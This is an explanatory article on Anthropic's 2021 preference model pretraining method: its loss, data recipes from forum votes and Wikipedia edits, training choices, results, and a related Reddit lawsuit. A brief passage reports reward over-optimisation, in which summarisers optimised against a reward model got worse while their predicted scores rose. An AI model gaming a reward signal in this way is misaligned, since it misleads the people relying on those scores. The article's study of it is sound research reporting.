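# Preference model pretraining: Anthropic's 2021 method for reward models that need less human feedback

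## What problem was preference model pretraining meant to solve?

Preference model pretraining (PMP) is a stage in the training of a preference model, a program that takes a text and returns one number, higher for texts that people are likely to prefer. Developers use preference models to train AI assistants. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wanted good preference models that needed fewer human judgements, because those judgements were expensive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021) introduced PMP, in which they trained preference models on millions of public comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before the usual training on much smaller sets.

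### From a language model to a preference model

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This stage, language-model pretraining, needs no human labels because the correct answer is already in the text. Askell and colleagues pretrained seven models this way, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained each on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and books, with about a tenth from Python code.

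A model at this point does little more than continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gave the right name, then went on to other politicians, internet gambling law and calendar entries. Next-token prediction had taught it what tends to follow such words on the web, but not how to distinguish a useful reply from one that is merely likely.

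A preference model makes that separation. To build one, developers keep the pretrained network and add a small output layer, usually called a head. At each token, the network computes a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point (8,192 numbers in Anthropic's largest model of 2021). The head combines the list at the final token, which represents the whole text, into a single score, r. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a preference model at OpenAI to judge summaries, and started the head from random values. They called it a reward model, which means the same thing.

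The head has to learn its scores from comparisons: pairs of texts, often two answers to one question, with one marked as better. The model scores both texts, and training reduces the preference loss,

loss = log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)),

where log is the natural logarithm and r_good and r_bad are the scores of the better and the worse text. The formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the gap between two scores fixes the probability that people prefer one item to the other:

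P(better text preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)).

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train game-playing and simulated robotic agents. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

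Suppose a model scores the better answer 3 and the worse answer 1. The better answer is ahead by 2, so the model predicts an 88% chance that it is preferred, and the loss is about 0.13. Other gaps give the following values.

| r_good − r_bad | Predicted preference for the better text | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

If a model gives two texts the same score, the loss is 0.69, and if it ranks them the wrong way round, the loss is higher. As the better text's score rises relative to the worse text's, the loss falls at a rate equal to the probability the model still gives to the worse text, which is 0.12 in the top row, 0.5 in the middle and 0.73 at the bottom. Pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore change it much more than pairs it already gets right. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score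 would change nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked the predicted percentages against people's actual choices for later Anthropic models. The predictions matched very closely for preference models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, but were slightly too close to 50% for those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness.

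### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a preference model is to filter a language model's answers. In best-of-N, the language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one the preference model scores highest. Bai and colleagues mostly set N to 16 when they used this method to collect data. Best-of-N leaves the language model unchanged, but every reply takes as much computing as N replies.

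In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes an answer and the preference model scores it. A learning algorithm uses the score as a reward, adjusting the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Bai and colleagues repeated this over about half a million prompts, too many for people to grade every answer as it appeared. Christiano and colleagues had faced the same problem with agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They collected human comparisons on under 1% of the agent's interactions, fit a reward model to them, and used that model to grade the rest.

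Because the preference model stands in for a human judge, optimising too strongly against it can make the language model's output worse. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisers more and more strongly against one reward model and asked people to rate the results. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted quality kept rising. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Trainers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the language model drifts from where it started. This limits the damage but doesn't make the preference model more accurate.

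Askell and colleagues also cared about the quality of the preference model because they expected the results of reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with it. They argued that a model that has great difficulty learning to recognise a good outcome will probably have difficulty learning to produce one.

RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert describes it as one of several components. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Preference models still matter for qualities such as tone and style, which are hard to check automatically.

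### Why human comparisons were the bottleneck

Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Their training set took thousands of hours of paid labelling and a lot of researchers' time to keep the quality up. They found that each doubling of the training set, from 8,000 up to 64,000 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. Another gain of that size would have required roughly 64,000 more comparisons for the single task of summarising short posts.

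Anthropic wanted a preference model for a general assistant, which people can ask about anything. Askell and colleagues reported that the datasets available for fine-tuning preference models, the last stage of training, typically held thousands to tens of thousands of comparison pairs.

The labels were also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Bai and colleagues vetted their workers more lightly, mainly by the quality of their writing, and found about 63% agreement between workers and researchers, where chance would give 50%. The tasks differed, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of supervision, but they suggest that reliable comparisons of open-ended conversation were hard to get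 cheaply.

Model replies became harder to judge as the models improved. Askell and colleagues had contractors chat with two models at once and pick the more helpful and honest reply at each turn, then converted about 6,000 of these choices into Elo scores. Between 197 million and 13 billion parameters, the scores rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and contractors preferred the 13-billion model to the next smaller one about 66% of the time. The 52-billion model won only 55% of its comparisons with the 13-billion model, and its Elo score was barely higher.

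The researchers believed that the two largest models differed in capability, and that the contractors missed the difference because they had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. The win rates can't confirm this, since they would be the same if the two models' everyday replies were about equally good. Either way, a quick comparison by a lightly trained worker gave less information about large models than about small ones, and training the workers better would make each comparison more expensive.

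The researchers wanted to improve sample efficiency, so that a preference model would need fewer fine-tuning comparisons to reach a given accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the better text the higher score. If one model reaches 70% after 5,000 comparisons and another does so after 500, the second is ten times as sample-efficient at that level, and its developers can spend the savings on more careful labels.

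### The proposal and its precursors

Language models had already shown one way around scarce labels, which was to learn as much as possible from plentiful text first. Askell and colleagues applied the same reasoning to preferences and put a new stage in the middle of the usual sequence:

language-model pretraining → preference model pretraining → fine-tuning.

In the middle stage, the model already has its scoring head and trains on millions of pairs taken from public websites, where people had created them for other purposes. Fine-tuning then uses the small set of comparisons that express the preferences the developers want. Without PMP, the model has to learn everything about ranking texts from that small set, including things that hold almost anywhere, such as that an answer is better if it addresses the question. With PMP, the model might learn these general things from the public data,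 so that the costly comparisons can be used for the developers' specific preferences.

Preference model pretraining depends on transfer, which means that training on one kind of comparison helps a model judge another. Transfer can fail if, for example, voters on a programming forum reward qualities that have no bearing on a good summary. A preference model trained on their votes would then have to unlearn those preferences. In the 2021 experiments, the benefit of what large models learned in general often outweighed the harm from what was misleading.

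*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) has a similar name but describes a different method. It changes how the language model itself is pretrained, for example by tagging each sentence of the training text as good or bad. PMP leaves that pretraining unchanged and adds a stage after it.

PMP was one part of a longer paper about making a general assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell and colleagues also tested prompting, in which they placed 14 invented conversations with a model assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's request. They then introduced context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without the prompt as it would make with it. They also compared preference models with imitation, meaning ordinary language-model training on good examples only. Preference models did much better where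 quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but hardly better on pass/fail questions such as whether code passes its tests. On graded tasks, imitation requires either discarding all but the best examples or training on mediocre ones, while a preference model can learn from both the better and the worse example in each pair.

Several parts of PMP had already been published. Stiennon and colleagues had used the same loss and the same kind of head, and had briefly suggested that training to predict feedback across many tasks might improve sample efficiency. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft had trained DialogRPT, a family of rankers, on 133 million pairs, most of them Reddit comments ranked by votes and replies. These rankers also gave each text one score and used an equivalent loss. Gao, Zhang and colleagues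 warned that votes are a distorted measure of quality. They also collected human judgements on 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, but used them only to set a handful of weights for combining the rankers' scores, whereas fine-tuning in PMP can change the entire model.

Askell and colleagues considered Delphi the closest work to their own. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained this model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations, such as whether it is acceptable to help a friend spread fake news. Like Anthropic's models, Delphi learned from a large set of human judgements and could then be adapted to related tasks, such as detecting hate speech. But its training data and those tasks all concerned ethics. Anthropic's researchers wanted transfer between much less similar domains, from votes on Stack Exchange answers to ranking summaries.

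## How are votes and edits turned into comparisons, and what do they measure?

Askell and colleagues made about 8.3 million training comparisons from archives of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and set aside another 84,000 for testing.

| Source | Training pairs | Texts compared | Which text counts as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | Two answers to one question | The one with the higher score, based on votes and acceptance |
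| Reddit | 1.1 million | Two comment threads that differ only in the last comment | The one whose last comment has more upvotes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | One section of a page, with and without suspected vandalism | The one without the vandalism |

### The recipe for each source

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as programming and mathematics. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked the question can mark one answer as accepted. Askell and colleagues combined the two signals into a whole-number score:

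score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer.

Answers with a negative vote total scored −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and skipped questions where this was impossible.

A base-2 logarithm rises by one each time its input doubles, so each step up the scale takes about twice as many votes as the one before.

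| Upvotes | Score if not accepted | Score if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5–10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11–21 | 4 | 5 |
| 22–44 | 5 | 6 |
| 45–89 | 6 | 7 |

Suppose a question has three answers. The asker accepted the first, which has 30 upvotes and scores 6. The second has 33 upvotes and the third has 24, and both score 5. The first answer ranks above the second despite having fewer votes. The second and third can't form a pair because their scores are tied, although nine votes separate them.

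Acceptance therefore adds about as much to an answer's score as doubling its votes. An accepted answer with 22 upvotes beats an unaccepted one with 44. Giving the asker this much weight makes some sense, because the asker knows whether the answer solved the problem. But askers may accept the first answer that works and never look at better ones that arrive later.

The rounding discards small differences between popular answers, which are probably noise. It doesn't help with answers that have few votes, where a single vote separates a score of 0 from a score of 1. Each comparison also records only which answer scored higher, not by how much. A pair scoring 6 and 5 gets the same label as a pair scoring 6 and −1, so the preference loss treats them alike.

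Reddit is a discussion site where users comment on posts and reply to one another's comments, which produces branching threads. Askell and colleagues took pairs of threads from an archive called Pushshift. The threads in each pair were identical up to the last comment, and they labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They removed deleted comments and comments by bots, and replaced usernames with aliases. They did not round the upvote counts here, so a one-vote difference could decide which thread was labelled better, even when both last comments were very popular.

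The researchers used only the fifty subreddits they believed had the best data. These include AskHistorians, personalfinance and explainlikeimfive, where people mostly want information or advice, but also Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting, where upvotes probably depend more on amusement. They left out AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, because it overlaps with Commonsense Morality, a dataset on which they later fine-tuned and tested their models. If they had included it, part of any improvement on that test might have come from the models having already seen similar material.

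The Wikipedia comparisons come from edits rather than votes. Wikipedia publishes every page's full edit history, and editors who undo a change often leave a short note explaining why. Askell and colleagues looked for changes that editors had quickly reversed as suspected vandalism, such as misleading, false or irrelevant additions, and labelled the restored text as better than the vandalised text. To keep the texts short, they used only the sections that the edit had changed and made a separate pair from each. They also removed links, citations, tables and image placeholders, and dropped sections such as bibliographies.

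A Wikipedia pair thus records an editor's decision that a change was damage. One text is normally acceptable and the other damaged, while two Stack Exchange answers may both be good. Because the citations are removed, a model can't spot a false statement by its missing source and has to rely on what it already knows or on how the passage reads.

The researchers also combined all three sets into one, called the Mix. They went through each set once, so the proportions reflect the number of pairs from each source: about 70% from Stack Exchange, 17% from Wikipedia and 13% from Reddit. They then converted the ranked pairs into judgements of single texts as good or bad, a step called binarisation.

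### What a vote records

An upvote shows that a reader liked a text, but the number of upvotes also depends on how many people saw it. Comments under a popular post get more votes than equally good comments under an obscure one. The 2021 recipes avoid this problem by pairing only texts from the same question or post.

The vote comparisons don't correct for timing. A comment posted in the first hour is visible for longer than one posted the next day, so if it gets 40 upvotes against 25, the extra 15 may reflect exposure rather than quality. Researchers at Stanford dealt with this in Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset of 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits on subjects from cooking to legal advice. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted later. That comment had less time to collect votes, so readers probably did prefer it.

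This rule discards every pair in which the earlier comment won, including those in which it was better. It also leaves other distortions in place. Voters can often see a comment's current score, and some may vote with the majority, so a few early votes could grow into a large lead for either comment. The rounding on Stack Exchange removes some small advantages of this kind, but an early answer that collects three times as many votes as a later one will still usually win the comparison.

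### Some sites teach more than others

Voters on different sites also reward different things. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, measured how much this matters for training preference models. The researchers collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. Their labels were simpler than Anthropic's. The answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) counted as better, with no bonus for acceptance. They trained a separate copy of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

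They then tested the copies on five collections of comparisons that had nothing to do with the three sites:

- PPE-Human contains choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot replies.
- PPE-Objective pairs correct with incorrect answers to questions that have a checkable solution.
- RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, with labels mainly from the language model GPT-4 and additional checks by people.
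- RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and includes replies with subtle flaws meant to mislead a preference model.
- RM-Bench covers code, mathematics and safety, as well as chat replies into which its makers had inserted factual errors.

The table gives the results in per cent, along with those of ArmoRM, an openly available preference model that Wang and colleagues used as a reference.

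| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange beat Reddit and Quora on all five tests. It also beat ArmoRM on two of them, although none of its answers came from a chatbot. Reddit scored eight points higher than Quora on RewardBench but lower on three other tests. At predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, Reddit was only five points better than chance. Wang and colleagues used their own sample of Reddit, so Anthropic's fifty chosen subreddits might have done better.

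The mathematics column is the most informative about what votes measure. The model trained on votes from the mathematics site predicted which chatbot reply people prefer (PPE-Human) as well as the model trained on all of Stack Exchange did. It came within two points of that model on RMB and RewardBench, and did better on RM-Bench, which includes mathematics. Wang and colleagues concluded that general preferences can transfer from one subject to another. A model trained on votes that reflected only mathematical correctness should have struggled on PPE-Human, so voters on the mathematics site presumably also reward some qualities that readers want everywhere, such as completeness. The experiment doesn't show which qualities these are, and it can't separate the effect of the voters from other differences between the sites, such as the kinds of questions people ask.

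Stack Exchange dominated the 2021 Mix only because it supplied the most pairs. The result from Wang and colleagues suggests that this was lucky, because Stack Exchange was also the most useful of the forums they tested. They didn't test Wikipedia edits.

### The pull of longer answers

A preference model can predict votes well without learning much about quality if some superficial feature correlates with winning. In 2021, Askell and colleagues found that the benefit of training only on the preference loss carried over poorly to other tasks. They suspected that the model was picking up trivial features, such as text length or how often certain tokens appear.

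Wang and colleagues measured the role of length. For each pair of Stack Exchange answers in a validation set, they recorded which answer was longer, which one voters preferred and which one the model preferred. They calculated the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two yes-or-no facts go together. If voters prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs in a balanced sample, the coefficient between length and their preference is 0.2. If a model picks the longer answer 70 times, its coefficient is 0.4, and it relies on length more than the voters' choices justify.

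In the researchers' data, voters tended to prefer longer answers, which need not be a bias, because a longer answer may be more complete. But the models' choices were more closely tied to length than the voters' were. The same was true of formatting marks such as headings and bullet points, though the link was weaker. The gap between models and voters shrank as the researchers used more data and larger models.

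They also divided the pairs into those where the longer answer had won and those where the shorter one had. Very early in training, the model got 82% of the first group right and only 57% of the second. A model that always chose the longer answer would have got 100% and 0%, so this one relied heavily on length but had already learned something else. With more training, its accuracy on the first group stayed about the same. Its accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, which means that each doubling of the data brought a similar gain. The model therefore did most of its later learning from pairs in which the shorter answer won, since it could get those right only by using something other than length.

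The change carried over to texts without votes in the training data. Wang and colleagues used preference models from different stages of training to select the highest-scoring of 256 chatbot answers to each prompt. The selected answers got shorter on average as training went on, and they were shorter with the 72-billion-parameter model than with the 7-billion-parameter one.

Comparisons that people make specifically to evaluate chatbots have a similar weakness. To measure it, Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted each label from the gap between the preference model's scores and from the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. If adding the style differences greatly improves the predictions, style probably influenced the labels. Adding them helped a lot for the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors and for labels by GPT-4, but very little for HelpSteer2, a dataset in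 which several trained annotators judged each answer under written guidelines. So the preference for long, heavily formatted text also occurs outside forum votes, and careful labelling can largely avoid it. The formula covered only length and formatting, and Wang and colleagues noted that emotional and cultural preferences are much harder to measure.

### The dispute over Reddit's data

The people who wrote and voted on these texts did not do so to train AI models. Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had used automated programs to copy users' comments and had trained its chatbot, Claude, on them without permission. *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the lawsuit cites the 2021 paper and its choice of subreddits. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims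 and would defend itself "vigorously".

That August, Reddit's lawyers cited the paper again in Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), pointing to the list of subreddits as evidence that Anthropic had been training on Reddit posts since at least December 2021. They also described how the researchers had used upvotes to label the better thread, and cited the figure of 1.1 million pairs. The paper gives the Pushshift archive as the source of those pairs. Reddit also alleges that Anthropic's own web crawler visited the site more than 100,000 times after the company said in July 2024 that it was blocking the crawler from Reddit.

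In the lawsuit, Reddit accuses Anthropic of breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass on its computer systems, interference with its agreements with users, and unfair competition. Reddit makes no copyright claim. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for licences, which require them to delete a post from their data if its author deletes it from the site. Askell and colleagues removed comments already marked as deleted, but anything a user deletes later stays in an archived copy.

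Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reported the next day. The order decides only where the case will be heard. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, noted that fair use, which has helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence against copyright claims but not contract claims. As of that article, on 26 September, Anthropic had not yet had to answer Reddit's allegations on their merits.

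A ruling against Anthropic could make forum data riskier to use without a licence. The direct loss to preference model pretraining would be small, because Reddit supplied the fewest pairs in the Mix and did worse than Stack Exchange on every test Wang and colleagues ran.

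## How was the model trained in 2021, and how much did it gain?

To train the model, Askell and colleagues rewrote every ranked pair, added a second loss to the preference loss, and put a marker at the end of each text. They adopted each change because models did better after fine-tuning with it than without it.

### From rankings to labels

The rewriting step, binarisation, replaces each ranked pair with two new ones. If text A ranks above text B, the model trains on these pairs:

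- GOOD:A > BAD:A
- BAD:B > GOOD:B

The sign ">" means that the sequence on the left should get the higher score. Both sequences in a new pair contain the same text and differ only in the label in front. The model therefore learns which label fits A and, separately, which label fits B, without ever comparing A with B.

The right label depends on the pair a text came from. A Stack Exchange answer with a score of 5 counts as GOOD if the other answer scored 3, and as BAD if the other answer scored 6. The model doesn't see the other answer, so the best it can do is estimate how often such a text wins. The preference loss is lowest when

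r(GOOD:x) − r(BAD:x) = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that a text like x is the better one in its pair. For answers that win three quarters of their pairs, the ideal gap is log 3, or about 1.1. For answers that win half of them, it is zero. The model can still learn degrees of quality this way, but they appear as confidence in a label. Nothing in this training fixes the score of a text that has no label.

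Askell and colleagues pretrained models on each version of the data and fine-tuned them on the same tests. On average, the models pretrained on binary pairs were about 5 percentage points more accurate after 500 fine-tuning pairs and 2 points after 5,000, although the results varied a lot between tests. For comparison, Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points each time they doubled their summary data.

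The result surprised some of the researchers, because a preference model is supposed to produce a ranking. They suggested that ranked pretraining teaches the model to order texts by votes, and that this order can be very different from the one the fine-tuning data requires. The model would then have to unlearn the old order before learning the new one. Pretraining on labels teaches a less specific order, so the model would have less to unlearn.

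They tested this idea on artificial data. They took 676 symbols, one for each ordered pair of capital letters, and ranked them at random. Each text was one symbol repeated several times, so the only thing to learn about a text was its symbol's rank. They then made four altered rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols. Each swap moves two symbols, which gives roughly the following amounts of disorder.

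| Random swaps | Symbols out of place |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 40 | 11% |
| 160 | 38% |
| 640 | 85% |

Anthropic's researchers pretrained one model on each altered ranking, and another on binary labels that marked the top half of the original ranking as good and the bottom half as bad. They then fine-tuned these five models, and a sixth without this pretraining, on the original ranking.

The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more fine-tuning pairs the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The binary labels worked about as well as the ranking with 40 swaps. They were less useful than a nearly correct ranking, which makes sense because they only give the order of two symbols from different halves, about half of all pairs.

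The experiment supports only part of the explanation, by confirming that learning the wrong ranking can make a model perform worse. The researchers took the binary labels from the original ranking used for fine-tuning, so none of the labels were wrong. Labels made from forum votes would reflect any mismatch between voters' preferences and those in the fine-tuning data. To test whether binarisation protects against this mismatch, the researchers would also have had to make binary labels from the scrambled rankings.

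### A second loss

During preference model pretraining, Askell and colleagues minimised the sum of two losses:

total loss = preference loss + language-modelling loss on the better sequence.

The language-modelling loss is the ordinary next-token loss from the first stage of training. The researchers gave the two losses equal weight and compared the combination with each loss alone. For this comparison they used the Reddit pairs, then fine-tuned on summaries and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They saw similar patterns with their other datasets.

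| Loss during PMP | Accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with no PMP |
|---|---|
| Preference loss only | Higher with few fine-tuning pairs, lower with more |
| Language-modelling loss only | About the same |
| Both | Consistently higher |

The middle row rules out the explanation that the models gained just from training on more forum text. The first row is more worrying for the basic idea of PMP, because a model trained only to predict votes did worse than one that had never been trained on them.

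The researchers suspected that the preference loss on its own teaches shortcuts such as text length. If so, having to predict the text may force the model to keep track of its content. Binarisation doesn't remove the length shortcut, because the model can still learn that GOOD usually goes with long texts, even though the two sequences in a pair are equally long. The preference loss may also gradually overwrite what the model knows about language, and the text-prediction loss may prevent this. The four-way comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

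With binary pairs, the better sequence is the one with the correct label, so the model also learns to predict the worse text after the label BAD. This part of PMP resembles the method of Korbak and colleagues, who tagged sentences as good or bad during language-model pretraining.

### The end marker and the settings

A preference model scores a text at its last token, but a few more words can reverse the text's meaning. Adding "for about an hour" to "This fixed the problem", for example, turns praise into criticism. If nothing marks the end, the model has to give a sensible score at any token where the text might stop. Askell and colleagues therefore added an end-of-context token to every text, reusing one that normally marks the start of a sequence, and read the score there. Accuracy improved both with and without PMP, so the token helps preference models in general and doesn't explain the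 gains from PMP.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, stayed constant within each stage.

| Setting | PMP | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per step | 512 | 32 |
| Learning rate, relative to language-model pretraining | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 for summaries and HellaSwag, 4 for the Ethics sets |

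Binarisation doubles the Mix from 8.3 million ranked pairs to 16.6 million. At 512 pairs per step, one pass takes about 32,000 steps. Each pair contains two texts of up to 1,024 tokens, so the model processes at most 34 billion tokens, compared with 400 billion in language-model pretraining. PMP therefore adds at most about a twelfth to the text processed, and probably much less, since many comments and answers are short. Developers need to do it only once, because they can fine-tune the same pretrained preference model for many purposes.

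The researchers trained all seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on each of the three sources and on the Mix. Larger models generally predicted held-out public comparisons better, but the largest fell below this trend. The researchers didn't know why, though they thought it might need more data or different settings, or might be near the limit set by randomness in the votes and edits. The largest model still gained more from PMP on the later tests than the smaller models did.

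### The seven tests

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned each model on seven sets of examples and measured its accuracy on held-out examples from the same set.

| Set | What the model has to judge |
|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Which of two summaries a trained labeller preferred |
| HellaSwag | Which ending fits the start of a description or a how-to article |
| Commonsense Morality | Whether an action is clearly wrong |
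| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty that comes with a role, is reasonable |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits someone's behaviour |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it |

The researchers gave the name Learn to Summarize to the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released, and reshuffled them into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs.

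*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) is a test of 70,000 problems, each with one real ending and three written by a language model. Zellers and colleagues repeatedly replaced false endings that a classifier could easily detect, then had people remove those that sounded realistic. People chose the right ending 95.6% of the time, while the best model tested chose it 47.3% of the time. Askell and colleagues made each training pair from the real ending and a randomly chosen false one.

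The last five sets come from the Ethics benchmark. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected more than 130,000 examples, mostly from crowdworkers. In one Utilitarianism pair, a mother insisting that her child text her during a first date is labelled more pleasant than her insisting on coming along. To keep the examples clear-cut, the researchers had other workers relabel them and discarded those on which people disagreed. The longer Commonsense Morality stories come from Reddit's AmItheAsshole forum, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) notes, so Askell and colleagues kept that forum out of their pretraining data.

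Each Ethics set has an ordinary test and a hard one, for which Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the examples to reduce superficial clues. Some sets are also scored more strictly. In Virtue, a model gets credit for a scenario only if it judges all five of the listed traits correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 50% on a pair of summaries. An average gain over the seven sets therefore combines quite different scales, and five of the seven are about ethics.

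### Large models gained, small ones did not

After 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP on the Mix had significantly improved the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but it didn't appear to help smaller ones. The large models still benefited after 5,000 pairs, but less. Askell and colleagues plotted these gains but didn't give exact values. They also reported that PMP often raised the accuracy that models eventually reached, rather than only speeding up fine-tuning.

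Public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia each improved results on a variety of tests, even where it had little in common with the fine-tuning data. This is the paper's best evidence for transfer. Arguments about programming have no obvious use in judging summaries of personal stories, so the models must have learned something more general.

The billion-parameter threshold may partly reflect the choice of tests. When Bai and colleagues trained preference models on the summary data in 2022, they saw a fairly sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suggested that this might be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written many of the summaries. All their preference models had gone through PMP, so the change can't be due to PMP alone.

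Since the three sources contain different material, the researchers also tried an ensemble of two models, one pretrained on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, both fine-tuned on summaries. This raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point, less than half of what Stiennon and colleagues gained by doubling their data. The two models probably made many of the same mistakes, or the remaining errors came largely from noise in the labels. Two labellers of the summary data agreed only 72% of the time.

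### Human text against machine text

People had written both texts in all the public pairs. Askell and colleagues also tried a variant that needs no votes on the worse text. They trained a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better texts in the Reddit pairs, then replaced the worse text in each pair with one generated by this model.

PMP on these pairs worked significantly better than PMP on ordinary Reddit pairs for HellaSwag and somewhat better for summaries. Results were mixed on the Ethics sets, which contain no machine-written text. The researchers suspected that the variant helps most when the test itself contains such text. In HellaSwag, all the wrong endings are machine-written, so a model that can recognise machine-written text can usually pick the right ending. Zellers and colleagues had found this in an older version of their test, where a model called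 BERT picked the right ending 74.8% of the time without seeing the beginning.

The summary data falls in between. About 44% of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used for their final reward models paired a human-written summary with a machine-written one. In the rest, both summaries came from models, so a preference for human writing doesn't help. Even when one summary is human-written, that preference can mislead, because people preferred summaries from OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

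The variant is attractive because developers could apply it to almost any good text, even if nobody had voted on it. But in RLHF, every answer the preference model scores comes from a language model. A preference model that has mainly learned to detect machine writing could lead the assistant to sound human without improving its answers.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

Only one of the seven tests, Learn to Summarize, resembles the intended use, in which people judge text a model wrote to carry out a task. Each HellaSwag question has one correct ending, and the Ethics examples leave out the disputed cases that an assistant may have to handle. None of the tests included open-ended conversation, which Anthropic wanted the method for.

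Even the summary test partly resembled the pretraining data. Stiennon and colleagues took their posts from Reddit, and about a sixth came from forums that Askell and colleagues also included in their Reddit pairs, such as tifu and relationship_advice. PMP may have included some of the same posts, though not the labellers' choices between summaries. This overlap can't explain all the gains, because pretraining on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia also helped.

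The figures for 500 pairs may also overstate the savings. The curves count how many pairs a model has seen so far in a training run. At 32 pairs per step, a model has taken only about 16 steps after 500 pairs, at a hundredth of the learning rate used in language-model pretraining. A model with PMP begins those steps with a trained scoring head, while a model without PMP has to train its head from scratch. A developer with only 500 comparisons could go through them several times or use a higher learning rate, which might close part of the gap. Askell and colleagues found that four passes worked better than one on the Ethics sets, but they used the same learning rate with and without PMP.

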